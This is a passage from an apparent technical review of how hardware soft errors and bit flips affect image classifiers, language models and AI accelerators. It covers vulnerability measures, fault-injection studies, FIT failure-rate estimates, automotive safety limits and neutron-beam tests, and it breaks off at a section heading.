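The pattern also does not hold outside convolutional networks. DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, has nearly the same size and accuracy as ResNet-50 but 2.5 times its AVF. Tonetto and colleagues injected faults into the transformers' attention blocks and classification layer, but into the other networks' convolutional layers, so the choice of layers may explain part of the difference.

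These percentages are per fault, and larger networks are usually exposed to more faults. By the cycle formula, VGG-16 needs about seven times as many cycles per image as AlexNet on a 48×48 array. If strikes arrive at a steady rate, VGG-16 receives about seven times as many during one classification. A drop in AVF from 4.3% to 3.0% would be far too small to offset that increase.

The ranking can reverse in studies that fix the share of flipped bits, because larger networks then receive more flips. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ flips per bit, the 8-bit weights of the ImageNet versions would contain about 550 flipped bits in VGG-16, 240 in AlexNet and 47 in ResNet-18. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) uses a per-bit rate, and in its tests AlexNet's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 51.16% at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

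*FT-ClipAct* reports that limiting the activations raised the area under the accuracy curve by 655% for VGG-16 and 173% for AlexNet. The larger gain implies that the unprotected VGG-16 did very badly. Its fault-free accuracy was 82.8%, and the protected version can hardly have averaged more than that, so the unprotected version averaged at most 82.8 ÷ 7.55, or about 11%. The same calculation gives at most 27% for AlexNet. If both figures cover the same range of fault rates, VGG-16 was probably the more fragile of the two, although the per-fault percentages suggest the opposite.

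### Are early layers more critical?

Early layers may be more vulnerable because an error in the first layer passes through the whole network and can spread to more values at each step. But the error also passes through more steps that can mask it, and the activation grids in early layers are large, so one wrong value is a tiny part of the whole.

Results differ on which layers are most vulnerable. Bires and colleagues found that the first three layers of ResNet8 were the most vulnerable. Li and colleagues found the opposite in AlexNet and attributed it to local response normalisation. Taheri and colleagues' 8-bit AlexNet for CIFAR-10 was also least vulnerable in its first convolutional layer. Cherezova and colleagues found that vulnerability varied between layers in their array, but they tested about 385 faults per layer, so small differences between neighbouring layers in their charts may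 be noise.

Software fault injection into weights tends to make early layers look more vulnerable for a reason unrelated to the network's robustness. In software, a flipped weight corrupts every output that uses it, which is 50,176 outputs in VGG-16's first layer but only 14 × 14 = 196 in its last convolutional layer. In an output-stationary array, the maximum number of outputs that one flip can corrupt is the same for both layers.

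Running time is a better reason to worry about early layers. On the same array, VGG-16's first two layers take about 15% of the cycles and its last three convolutional layers about 7%. If their AVFs were equal, faults in the first two would cause about twice as many errors as faults in the last three. A layer can therefore cause the most errors without being the most vulnerable per fault, and papers that call a layer "critical" don't always specify which they mean.

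### Are ResNets more robust?

ResNets were less vulnerable than VGG networks in both comparisons above that included the two families. Tonetto and colleagues' tests of ten networks give little support to the usual explanation, which is skip connections. The three networks with the highest AVFs, MobileNetV2 and the two transformers, all have skip connections. GoogLeNet has none, yet its AVF is about the same as that of ResNet-18, which has almost the same accuracy. InceptionV3 also has none and was slightly less vulnerable than ResNet-50.

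Skip connections may still help, since MobileNetV2 differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, including its size. But a skip connection both preserves and dilutes errors, and any net effect is small enough for other features to hide. ResNet-18's advantage over VGG-16 could equally come from averaging the last grid, from batch normalisation keeping activations in a narrow range during training, or from VGG-16's large fully connected layers. The three-network experiment can't separate these possible causes.

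### Why one network gets several figures

ResNet-18 has a rate of 1.5% in a study that used CIFAR-10 and 0.64% in one that used ImageNet. ImageNet's larger images may lower the rate because the same fault affects a smaller share of a layer, although its 1,000 classes might raise it by giving the network more close competitors to choose among. ResNet-18's first layer produces 112 × 112 × 64 outputs for an ImageNet photograph, about 800,000, while a common CIFAR-10 version produces 32 × 32 × 64, or about 66,000. A fault that corrupts 48 outputs therefore affects 0.006% of the layer with ImageNet and 0.07% with CIFAR-10.

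A task can also be harder without having more classes. Accumulator faults in LeNet changed the answer more than ten times as often on CIFAR-10 as on handwritten digits, though both datasets have ten classes. The number of classes matters most for the top-five criteria.

The size of the accelerator's array also affects how far a fault spreads. A flipped weight corrupts 4.5 outputs on average in an 8×8 array and 24.5 in a 48×48 array. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* therefore includes the number of processing elements (PEs), along with the number format, in its hardware-level assessment. In SAFFIRA's equations, the output-stationary array has one PE for every element of the output matrix. If Pappalardo and colleagues simulated such an array for each layer, one flipped activation could reach all 512 channels of a late VGG-16 layer, which is impossible in an 8×8 array.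 That alone could explain why their ResNet-18 figure is higher than Tonetto and colleagues'.

The number format can affect the rate more than the choice among these networks does. AlexNet's rate rose 19-fold, from 0.38% to 7.19%, when Li and colleagues changed only the format, while the rates of the three networks in the SAFFIRA experiment are within a factor of three of each other. "Integer" is also an imprecise description, because Pappalardo and colleagues do not state how many bits their three CIFAR-10 networks used, although they give 8 and 16 for LeNet-5.

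In *Hardware-Aware Software-Based Fault Injection Platform for DNN Accelerators*, Vacca and Buccellato (2025) show how much the injection method can matter. They tested a small CIFAR-10 classifier using three methods, with 5,000 injections. The tests also differed in the kind of fault injected, and most of the faults were permanent.

| Injection method | CIFAR-10 runs misclassified | Handwritten digits misclassified |
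|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in the network's weights, in software | 6.32% | 3.62% |
| Bit flips in an FPGA's configuration memory | 15.24% | 11.38% |
| A bit of one PE's weight stuck at 0 or 1, in a model of a 14×14 array | 60.29% | 19.68% |

The CIFAR-10 figures differ by a factor of almost ten for one network. Vacca and Buccellato attribute the gap between the last two methods to the FPGA bit flips landing at random, often in places the array doesn't use, while their model always injects faults into a processing element.

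They also use "silent data corruption" (SDC) for a change in the top class's score that leaves the class the same, so their SDC figures exclude the misclassifications that most other papers call SDC. For CIFAR-10 in the array model, they report 60.29% misclassification and 81.41% SDC. Under that definition no fault can count as both, but the two rates add up to 142%, so they can't both be shares of the same faults. Their SDC figures aren't comparable with the 1.5% for ResNet-18, because the two measure different events.

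### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would run AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on the same images at the same resolution, with the same number of bits and the same method of choosing the scale factors. It would also use the same array size, dataflow and batch size. The paper would have to say which version of each network it used, since versions of VGG-16 differ in their number of fully connected layers and versions of AlexNet differ in whether they include normalisation.

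The researcher would pick a random bit and a random cycle from the whole run, including idle PEs and fully connected layers, so each layer would count in proportion to its running time without later weighting. Tonetto and colleagues instead injected the same number of faults into each layer they tested and pooled all the runs, so a short layer affects their AVF as much as a long one.

Telling an AVF of 0.6% from one of 0.4% with an 80% chance of success would take about 19,500 faults per network, each with a new image. This would take little compute by current standards. Tonetto and colleagues injected far more faults than that into ResNet-18 at register-transfer level in 1.8 hours.

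Such an experiment would rank the three networks but would not show why they differ. Testing the effect of skip connections would require training the same network with and without them. That is practical at this size, because ResNet's designers trained an 18-layer network both ways and got almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing the final averaging with a larger fully connected layer would similarly test the effect of the averaging.

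## Does the same measure work for language models?

An image classifier gives each image one label, so a single comparison shows whether a fault changed the answer. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT2, an early model), picks one, adds it to the text and uses the longer text to choose the next. This gives a top-ranked token at each step but no top class for the whole answer.

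If a fault changes one token, the model generates every later token from different text, so the rest of the answer can change even though the hardware computes it correctly. The new answer may still be right. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for protecting language models, gives the example of a model that answers "There are 5 people" without a fault. The paper accepts "The number of people is 5" as correct and counts "There are 4 people" as a corruption.

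The golden run also needs care because chatbots usually choose among high-scoring tokens partly at random, so two fault-free runs can differ. Fault-injection studies typically avoid this by always taking the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). In one such study, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), all 60 fault-free trials run this way matched their baselines token by token. In a service that chooses tokens partly at random, a fault shifts the odds of each answer, and comparing two runs can't separate that shift from chance.

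### Criteria for generated text

The strictest criterion counts any changed token as silent corruption. Yamamoto and Matsuura also measure how much of the text changed. Their token diff ratio is the share of positions at which the two texts have different tokens. ROUGE-L, a standard score from 0 to 1, depends on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The table shows these measures for the example above, treating each word as one token.

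| Answer after the fault | Any token changed | Token diff ratio | ROUGE-L | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 4 people | Yes | 25% | 0.75 | Wrong |
| There are exactly 5 people | Yes | 60% | 0.89 | Right |
| The number of people is 5 | Yes | 83% | 0.20 | Right |

The wrong answer has the lowest token diff ratio because one inserted word shifts every word after it. ROUGE-L handles the inserted word well but scores the reworded answer far lower than the wrong one.

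Sun, Zhu and colleagues judge the output by its meaning instead, and count a run as corrupted only if the text no longer contains the information the question asked for. By this criterion, between 0.92% and 3.03% of single bit flips in unprotected models cause silent corruption.

Many researchers use the score on a standard test, such as the share of maths problems solved or of programs that pass their unit tests. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) divide the score with faults by the score without them, so 0.97 means the model lost 3% of its score. Like the accuracy loss of an image classifier, this ratio does not show changes that cancel out. In some of their experiments, accuracy on a truthfulness test rose under faults.

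A test score is also uninformative if the model does badly without any fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that faults barely affected answers to questions in languages the models knew poorly, because accuracy was already close to guessing.

Some criteria describe how bad the text is. Sun, Coalson and colleagues divide wrong answers into distorted ones, with repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain an error. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 13.28% of outputs were distorted after two flips in one stored weight, compared with about 1% after flips in an activation. Most wrong answers were only subtly wrong. However, the team compares each answer with the true solution rather than with the golden run, so the subtly wrong answers probably include many mistakes that the model also makes on healthy hardware.

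### Single flips in GPU instructions

In an early study, *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) tested five models, including BERT, GPT2 and T5, and found them "quite resilient" overall, although the results varied with the input, architecture and task.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers that individual instructions read on a real Nvidia A100 GPU. They tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, ranging from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, and counted any changed token as silent corruption.

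One flip caused a crash or a changed token in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip acted alone, eight would do so with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.217)^{8}\approx 85.9\%$$

so the flips seem to act almost independently.

Most of these failures were crashes. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-flip runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions. If that is the total for all six models, the rate is about 1.1%, which fits their results for individual bits. Their "model vulnerability factor" counts both crashes and silent corruptions, so its value of around 20% is not comparable with a 3% rate of top-1 class changes.

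Crashes are common because a GPU also uses its registers to calculate memory addresses. A flipped bit can produce an illegal address, which stops the program. Tools that flip bits in a layer's activations can't reproduce these crashes. If the wrong address is legal, the program may store a correct number in the wrong place. Such address errors caused 11% of the silent corruptions, and numerical errors caused the other 89%. In one numerical error, a flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷.

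Chai and colleagues also flipped specific bit positions, 500 times each. The silent corruption rate stayed below about 1.2% for every position they tested up to bit 28, but reached 23.4% in GPT2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2 for bit 30, which is also the most dangerous bit in image classifiers.

### Where in the answer the fault strikes

A language model first reads the whole prompt (the prefill stage) and stores intermediate results for each token in a memory area called the KV cache. It then generates tokens one by one (the decode stage), reusing the cache. Huang, Di and Li built a fault injector, LLMFI, that can target either stage or the step that produces the first token.

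Each run flipped one bit in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B or Gemma-7B, which have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 13 tasks in 16-bit floating point. A flip in an activation simulated a fault in an arithmetic unit, and a flip in a weight simulated a fault in memory. The table shows the accuracy lost on four of the tasks, in percentage points, averaged over the three models. ARC has multiple-choice questions, BoolQ has yes/no questions, and HumanEval is a programming test.

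| Task | Accuracy without faults | Activation flip: prefill / first token / decode | Weight flip: prefill / first token / decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.3% | 0.6 / 2.9 / 0.1 | 1.4 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 0.9 / 4.2 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 / 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | 0.8 / 1.3 / 0.8 | 1.9 / 2.2 / 1.0 |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | 2.3 / 4.0 / 0.4 | 4.2 / 5.0 / 0.6 |

For ARC and BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a later fault can hardly affect the result. For GSM8K and HumanEval, which need long answers, a flipped weight does more damage than a flipped activation because the model keeps using the weight for every later token. A weight that is wrong only while it passes through a register in a systolic array would not have this effect.

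The first-token figures are high partly because of how LLMFI works. A normal system gets the first token from the prefill pass itself, but LLMFI processes the last token of the prompt again in a separate pass, so that it can aim faults at that step. This work is a small part of the computation, and a random strike is unlikely to hit it. Suppose a program takes 200 steps to write and all steps last equally long. Leaving prefill aside, the average loss from an activation flip on HumanEval is

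$$\frac{1\times 4.0+199\times 0.4}{200}\approx 0.42\text{ points}$$

and the first token contributes only about 5% of that. The decode figure may itself be too low, because Huang, Di and Li note that some of their faults landed after the end of a short answer.

Individual tokens also differ in vulnerability. In one GSM8K problem, Huang, Di and Li injected 100 faults at every fourth step between steps 4 and 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suggest that these two steps produced tokens the reasoning depended on, such as numbers used in the calculation. An average over all steps hides these drops, much as an average over a whole network hides its most vulnerable layer.

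### Many flips in stored weights

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead flipped bits throughout the model's stored parameters. They varied the bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is wrong, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and ran ten trials at each setting. Three reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, attempted problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and eight others wrote programs for LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types.

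| Type | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Logical corruption | Fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops |
| Language drift | Grammatical text that mixes languages |
| Premature termination | Reasoning that stops before it is complete |
| Token corruption | Repeated or malformed tokens |

On the mathematics problems, logical corruption dominated at the lowest rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at the highest. The change was more abrupt in programming, where logical corruption dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and all the wrong answers at higher rates were token corruption.

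Counting the flipped bits makes these rates easier to compare with single flips. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits.

| Bit error rate | Expected flips | Expected flips in the highest exponent bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 112 | 7 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 11,200 | 700 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 11 million | 700,000 |

At a bit-flip rate of 10⁻¹², about nine trials in ten would contain no flipped bit. Models of this size often fail competition problems on fault-free hardware, so faults may not be the cause of much of the logical corruption at the lowest rates. At 10⁻⁸, about 70 weights would have a flip in their most dangerous bit, so the collapse into meaningless tokens is unsurprising.

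The higher rates also apply to on-chip memory, for which Wen and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ as typical at normal voltage. They give only 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for main memory with error correction. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and most chips keep most of it in main memory and load it in portions. Applying an on-chip rate to all the weights therefore probably exaggerates the damage.

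The results show how text degrades as errors accumulate, but they can't give the probability that one particle strike in a multiplier will spoil an answer.

### What carries over from image classifiers

The most consistent finding is that the harm from a bit flip depends on the bit's position. Huang, Di and Li found that flipping bit 14, the highest exponent bit in 16-bit floating point, lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%. Accuracy was at least 80.46% for every other position. Sun, Coalson and colleagues also found bit 14 the most harmful.

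The range of the number format also matters. Both groups found bfloat16 more vulnerable than float16. Bfloat16 uses eight of its 16 bits for the exponent, while float16 uses five, so bfloat16 can hold numbers about as large as a 32-bit float can. Sun, Coalson and colleagues found that versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights kept nearly all their accuracy.

Very large values appear to cause most of the harm, as they did in AlexNet. Sun, Zhu and colleagues forced extreme activations in selected layers back into their normal range, which reduced silent corruption by 92.92% on average.

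Layer normalisation, which divides each token's values by a measure of their spread, protects language models much as local response normalisation protects AlexNet. Chai and colleagues found that a wrong value in a normalisation layer spoiled the output less than 2% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a wrong value in the last layer, which scores the vocabulary, spoiled the output more than 18% of the time.

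The effect of model size is less clear. Among the convolutional networks that Tonetto and colleagues tested, larger ones were usually less vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found the same within each model family when they counted crashes, but not consistently when they looked at individual tasks. Sun, Coalson and colleagues found no clear trend across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

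### What depends on the task

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so the measured effect of a fault depends much more on the task. Sun, Coalson and colleagues found that faults lowered scores by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks that require longer text. Scores fell most on GSM8K, by 3.85% on average.

Chai and colleagues found the opposite for GSM8K, which was among their more robust tasks. Some models still solved their problem about 60% of the time after eight bit flips. On WikiText-2, which tests how well a model predicts the words of an encyclopedia text, GPT2's share of correct runs fell from 68.6% to below 10%.

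The two studies measured different things. Sun, Coalson and colleagues studied flips in weights and activations, and their method could not capture the crashes that dominate the GPU results. Their ranking is more reliable for those flips, however, because they used 100 inputs per task. Chai and colleagues used one question or passage per task, and for the accuracy tests they chose one that the model reliably got right, so their ranking may reflect those particular examples.

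A language model can also recover from a fault while generating a long answer. Sun, Coalson and colleagues had models reason step by step on GSM8K and flipped activation bits only during the reasoning, which hardly changed the final accuracy. When they prompted the models to give only the answer, faults reduced accuracy more. An image classifier can't recover this way because it produces its answer in one pass.

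Even the finished text may not be the right place to measure the effect of a fault on an agent, a language model that uses tools and acts on the results. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one weight per run and followed complete tasks. Depending on the model, agents still completed 3.3% to 25.9% of the tasks in which they sent a tool a malformed request, sometimes because they noticed that nothing had happened and tried again. They never recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit.

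Comparing each output with the golden (fault-free) run would count tasks as corrupted even when the agent recovered, and a score based only on completed tasks would leave out the extra tokens that recovery took. In a test of smart-home commands, faults lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% but raised the average number of generated tokens by 51.3%, mostly because of token storms. Other faults left the agent's text fluent and its requests valid, but the requests contained a wrong number or sent a message to the wrong recipient.

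## How does a percentage become an expected failure rate?

A vulnerability percentage is the estimated chance that a flipped bit causes a failure. To estimate how often a chip will fail, engineers also need to know how often its bits flip. They state both rates in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of events in a billion hours of operation. A chip with a rate of 1 FIT fails about once in 114,000 years, and a million such chips running continuously produce about nine failures a year.

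Li and colleagues calculate the rate of an accelerator by adding up its components:

$$\text{FIT}=\sum_{c} R_{\text{raw}}\cdot S_c\cdot P_c$$

Here R_raw is the raw fault rate (the expected number of bit flips per megabit of storage per billion hours), S_c is the size of component c in megabits, and P_c is the probability that a flip in that component causes silent data corruption.

### The buffers of Eyeriss

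In their 2017 study, Li and colleagues applied the formula to Eyeriss, the MIT accelerator. They scaled the chip from its original 65-nanometre manufacturing process to 16 nanometres, which gave it 1,344 PEs and a shared buffer of 784 kilobytes. They used a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated from a measurement at 28 nanometres.

The shared buffer holds 784 × 8 ÷ 1,024 = 6.125 megabits, so it should have 6.125 × 20.49 = 125.5 bit flips per billion hours. With ConvNet, the small CIFAR-10 network, 69.70% of flips in this buffer changed the top class, which gives an expected failure rate of 87.47 FIT. With AlexNet, only 0.16% did, which gives 0.20 FIT.

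| Component | Total size | ConvNet | AlexNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared buffer | 6.125 Mb | 69.70%, 87.47 FIT | 0.16%, 0.20 FIT | 0.03%, 0.04 FIT |
| Filter memories in the PEs | 4.62 Mb | 66.37%, 62.74 FIT | 3.17%, 3.00 FIT | 4.13%, 3.90 FIT |
| Image registers in the PEs | 0.25 Mb | 70.90%, 3.57 FIT | 0%, 0 FIT | 0%, 0 FIT |
| Partial-sum registers in the PEs | 0.50 Mb | 27.98%, 2.82 FIT | 0.06%, 0.006 FIT | 0%, 0 FIT |

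The published failure rates follow only if the sizes Li and colleagues list for the three memories inside each PE are corrected from kilobytes to kilobits. They list the filter memory as 3.52 KB per PE, which would make 37 megabits in total and 503 FIT for ConvNet, eight times the published rate. At that size, AlexNet's filter memories would fail at 24 FIT instead of 3.

A large component with a low percentage can fail more often than a small one with a high percentage. ConvNet's image registers have the highest percentage in the table, 70.90%, but they are so small that they contribute only 3.57 FIT. A flip in NiN's filter memories changes the class 4.13% of the time, but they are about 18 times as large and contribute 3.90 FIT.

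The datapath latches, which hold numbers on their way through the multipliers and adders, fail far less often than the buffers. In the same 16-bit format, Li and colleagues calculate datapath rates of 0.84 FIT for ConvNet, 0.004 for NiN and 0.002 for AlexNet. NiN's filter memories fail almost a thousand times as often as its datapath. The buffers hold many more bits, and the chip reads each number in a buffer repeatedly but each number in a latch only once. This comparison holds only for buffers without an error-correcting code.

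The failure rate depends on the number format. AlexNet's datapath has a failure rate of 0.42 FIT in the wide-range 32-bit fixed-point format and 0.002 FIT in the narrow-range one.

Li and colleagues' rates are probably too high for hardware that is partly idle. They used their SDC probability in place of the AVF in the formula, which amounts to assuming that every bit of the buffer holds data the network will still use. A layer that produces 64 channels of 32×32 activations fills only 128 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, so ConvNet, which takes small images, may leave much of a 784-kilobyte buffer empty. Its true rate could then be well below 87 FIT.

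### What the 10 FIT limit covers

Studies of accelerators usually compare their results with a limit of 10 FIT from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Tyagi and colleagues give airbags and antilock brakes as examples of ASIL D, and brake lights and active suspension as examples of ASIL B and C.

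For ASIL D, the standard's hardware part sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is 10 FIT. For ASIL B and C the target is 100 FIT. These targets limit how often random hardware failures violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its brakes". They cover failures anywhere in the system that performs the function, which can include sensors, several chips and the electronics that drive the brakes.

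A chip can use only part of the 10 FIT because other components need a share and permanent defects count against the same total. But a corruption counts only if it leads to a violation of the safety goal. If another part of the system detects the error, for example, the car may still brake. The standard therefore has no rule that a chip may suffer 10 silent corruptions in a billion hours.

Papers have taken the chip-level reading of the 10 FIT limit from one another. Li and colleagues wrote that the standard requires a soft-error rate below 10 FIT for the whole chip that carries the accelerator, and cited a 2016 conference keynote for it. After acceptance, they reworded two other mentions of the limit to use "suggest". The paper by He and colleagues cites Li and colleagues for giving each component a share of the 10 FIT in proportion to its area, and Tyagi and colleagues cite both papers.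 Dividing the limit by area is a convention of these studies. It is useful for comparing designs, but exceeding such a share doesn't prove that a car would break the standard.

### Two accelerators, two verdicts

He and colleagues estimated the failure rate of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, with 46 million injected faults. Their formula includes the idle time that Li and colleagues left out:

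$$\text{FIT}=R_{\text{raw}}\cdot N\cdot\sum_{\ell} t_{\ell}\sum_{k} f_k\,(1-I_{k,\ell})(1-M_{k,\ell})$$

N is the number of flip-flops, and R_raw is now the raw rate of a single flip-flop. The sums run over the layers ℓ and the kinds of flip-flop k. The weight t is the layer's share of the running time, f is the share of flip-flops of that kind, I is the probability that such a flip-flop is idle, and M is the probability that the network masks a fault in it. The double sum is the chip's AVF.

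The estimated failure rate for NVDLA running the object detector YOLO was 9.5 FIT, where a run counted as a failure if its precision score changed by more than 10%. The flip-flops take up about 2% of the area of a self-driving car's chip, so He and colleagues gave them a budget of 0.2 FIT. The estimate is about 48 times that budget. The global control registers contributed the most, but the rates for three image networks stayed above 0.2 FIT even when He and colleagues assumed that those registers never fail. Networks in 16-bit floating point usually failed more often than the same networks in 16-bit or 8-bit integers.

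Tyagi and colleagues reached a less severe conclusion about Arm's Ethos-U55, which comes in four sizes with 32 to 256 multiply-accumulate units. They injected over two million faults per application at register-transfer level while the processor ran two image classifiers and Wav2Letter, a speech recogniser. All four sizes exceeded their share of the ASIL D limit but stayed within their share of the limit for ASIL B and C.

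The two studies made different assumptions.

| | NVDLA | Ethos-U55 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate of the flip-flops | 600 FIT per megabyte | 50 FIT per megabyte at 16 nm, 10 at 7 nm |
| What counts as a failure | Wrong answers, time-outs and every fault in active global control | Wrong answers only |
| Rule for a wrong answer | Top-1 class change, or a score 10% or 20% different | Top-1 class change, or a worse word error rate |
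| Budget | 0.2 FIT | 0.12 to 0.27 FIT |

The raw rate alone accounts for a factor of 12. With the Ethos study's 16-nanometre rate, NVDLA's 9.5 FIT would fall to about 0.8 FIT, four times its budget. With the 7-nanometre rate, it would fall to 0.16 FIT, which is within budget. The raw rate has nothing to do with neural networks, yet it can determine whether NVDLA meets its budget. The way He and colleagues treat control faults also raises their estimate, although most such faults did cause a failure in their register-level simulations.

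How far the Ethos-U55 misses its target is uncertain. Tyagi and colleagues state the limit per inference, which is the hourly budget multiplied by the running time. For the smallest version, they give 0.12 as both the fraction of the chip's area and the budget in FIT, although 12% of 10 FIT is 1.2 FIT. Their limit of 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per inference matches their stated running time of 0.3 milliseconds only if the budget is 1.2 FIT. A budget of 0.12 FIT would imply a running time of 3 milliseconds.

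Both times look too short for ResNet-18, which needs about 1.8 billion MACs per ImageNet image. At 256 MACs per cycle and 1 GHz, that takes at least 7 milliseconds. A longer run allows more failures per inference, so the network's true limit could be higher than the printed one. Run time probably also explains part of the difference between applications, since Wav2Letter had the highest failure rate per inference and CifarNet, the smallest network, had the lowest.

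Tyagi and colleagues put the probability of a flip in one flip-flop in one clock cycle at around 10⁻¹⁸, but this figure also appears to be per second. Their formula converts 50 FIT per megabyte to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second, or 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ per cycle at 1 GHz. The chance of two independent flips in one run is still negligible.

### Measuring the rate with a neutron beam

A neutron beam lets researchers measure the product of raw rate, size and vulnerability directly. At sea level, about 13 neutrons from cosmic rays arrive per square centimetre per hour, too few for a test in ordinary conditions. The ChipIR facility at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England delivers about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second, with a mix of energies close to the natural one. That is almost a billion times the natural flux, so one minute in the beam corresponds to about 1,840 years at sea level.

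Researchers place the chip in the beam, run a network repeatedly on the same images and compare each output with the golden run. They divide the number of errors by the fluence, the total number of neutrons per square centimetre that reached the chip, to get a cross-section σ. This is the area that a neutron would have to hit to cause an error. The rate at sea level is then

$$\text{FIT}=\sigma\times 13\times 10^{9}$$

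with σ in square centimetres. The rate scales with the flux, so it is higher at altitude.

The conversion is valid only if neutrons cause errors one at a time, as they would in normal use. For this reason, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the error rate below one per thousand runs. Since a crash can stop the test, a program restarted the application if it froze, and a switch cut the power if the whole computer stopped responding.

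The neutron beam hits every part of the chip in its path, including control circuits, gates and parts that the manufacturer has never documented. Researchers don't have to assume a raw fault rate or how many bits a strike flips. However, they see only the output and cannot tell where a fault started. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a set-up for the ChipIR beamline that reduces this problem by running the network on a reconfigurable chip whose entire internal state can be read out during the test.

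A sea-level rate from ChipIR also leaves out some causes of soft errors. Slow "thermal" neutrons, whose number depends on the surroundings, can cause them by reacting with boron-10, an isotope found in some chips. Alpha particles from radioactive traces in a chip's packaging also flip bits. The NVDLA and Ethos studies used raw rates from alpha-particle experiments, so their estimates and the beam results cover different sources of the same kind of fault.

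### Google's TPU in the beam

Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested the Coral Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator with an 8-bit systolic array and input buffers without error-correcting code. They ran two image classifiers, Inception v4 and ResNet-50, and two object detectors, MobileNet v2 and MobileDet. They counted any difference in the output as silent corruption, and called it critical if it changed the class or significantly altered a detection. The FIT rates below follow from their cross-sections.

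| Network | Any change in the output | Share that was critical | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.14 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.24 FIT |
| MobileNet v2 | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 4.9 FIT |
| MobileDet | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

Rech Junior and colleagues give ResNet-50's rate as about 270 FIT in their text, though their chart implies 219 FIT. With either figure, critical errors, which change the predicted class, come to less than a third of a FIT. Counting every changed output therefore gives a failure rate about 900 times higher than counting only changed classes.

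Tests of single convolutions help explain why so few errors were critical. In most of these tests, more than half of the corrupted outputs had only one wrong number, and in 91% of the corruptions the error was exactly one level of the 8-bit scale. Errors this small tend to fade in later layers.

The critical shares are based on few events. If all 16 tested programs got about the same beam time, ResNet-50 produced roughly 3,600 output errors, and about four of them changed the class, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

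The same team found that the two detectors' cross-section was about 25 times smaller for thermal neutrons than for ordinary ones. They could not convert the thermal cross-section into a failure rate at sea level because that requires knowing the chip's surroundings. Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues (2024) tested the same accelerator with neutrons of a single energy, 14 million electronvolts. Those results are harder to scale to sea level because a neutron's chance of causing an error depends on its energy.

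More recently, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues exposed six vision transformers to the beam at ChipIR (*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, 2025). They report that the exposure was equivalent to 258 billion years at sea level, but the flux they give implies 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

Coelho and colleagues found that ViT-16, the larger of their two standard transformers, had 5.31 times the silent-corruption rate of ViT-8. They attribute this to ViT-16 having 16 attention heads (blocks that relate parts of the image to each other) instead of eight. Very few of the errors changed the predicted class in any of the six models.

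To find out which part of a transformer causes the changes in predicted class, the researchers ran its parts separately in the beam, saved the corrupted results, and then inserted them into the complete model. The transformer layers had the highest error rate, but their errors rarely changed the predicted class. The patch embedding is the first step, which turns pieces of the image into lists of numbers. Errors there changed the predicted class 15% of the time in ViT-8 and 20% of the time in ViT-16.

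### GPUs in the beam

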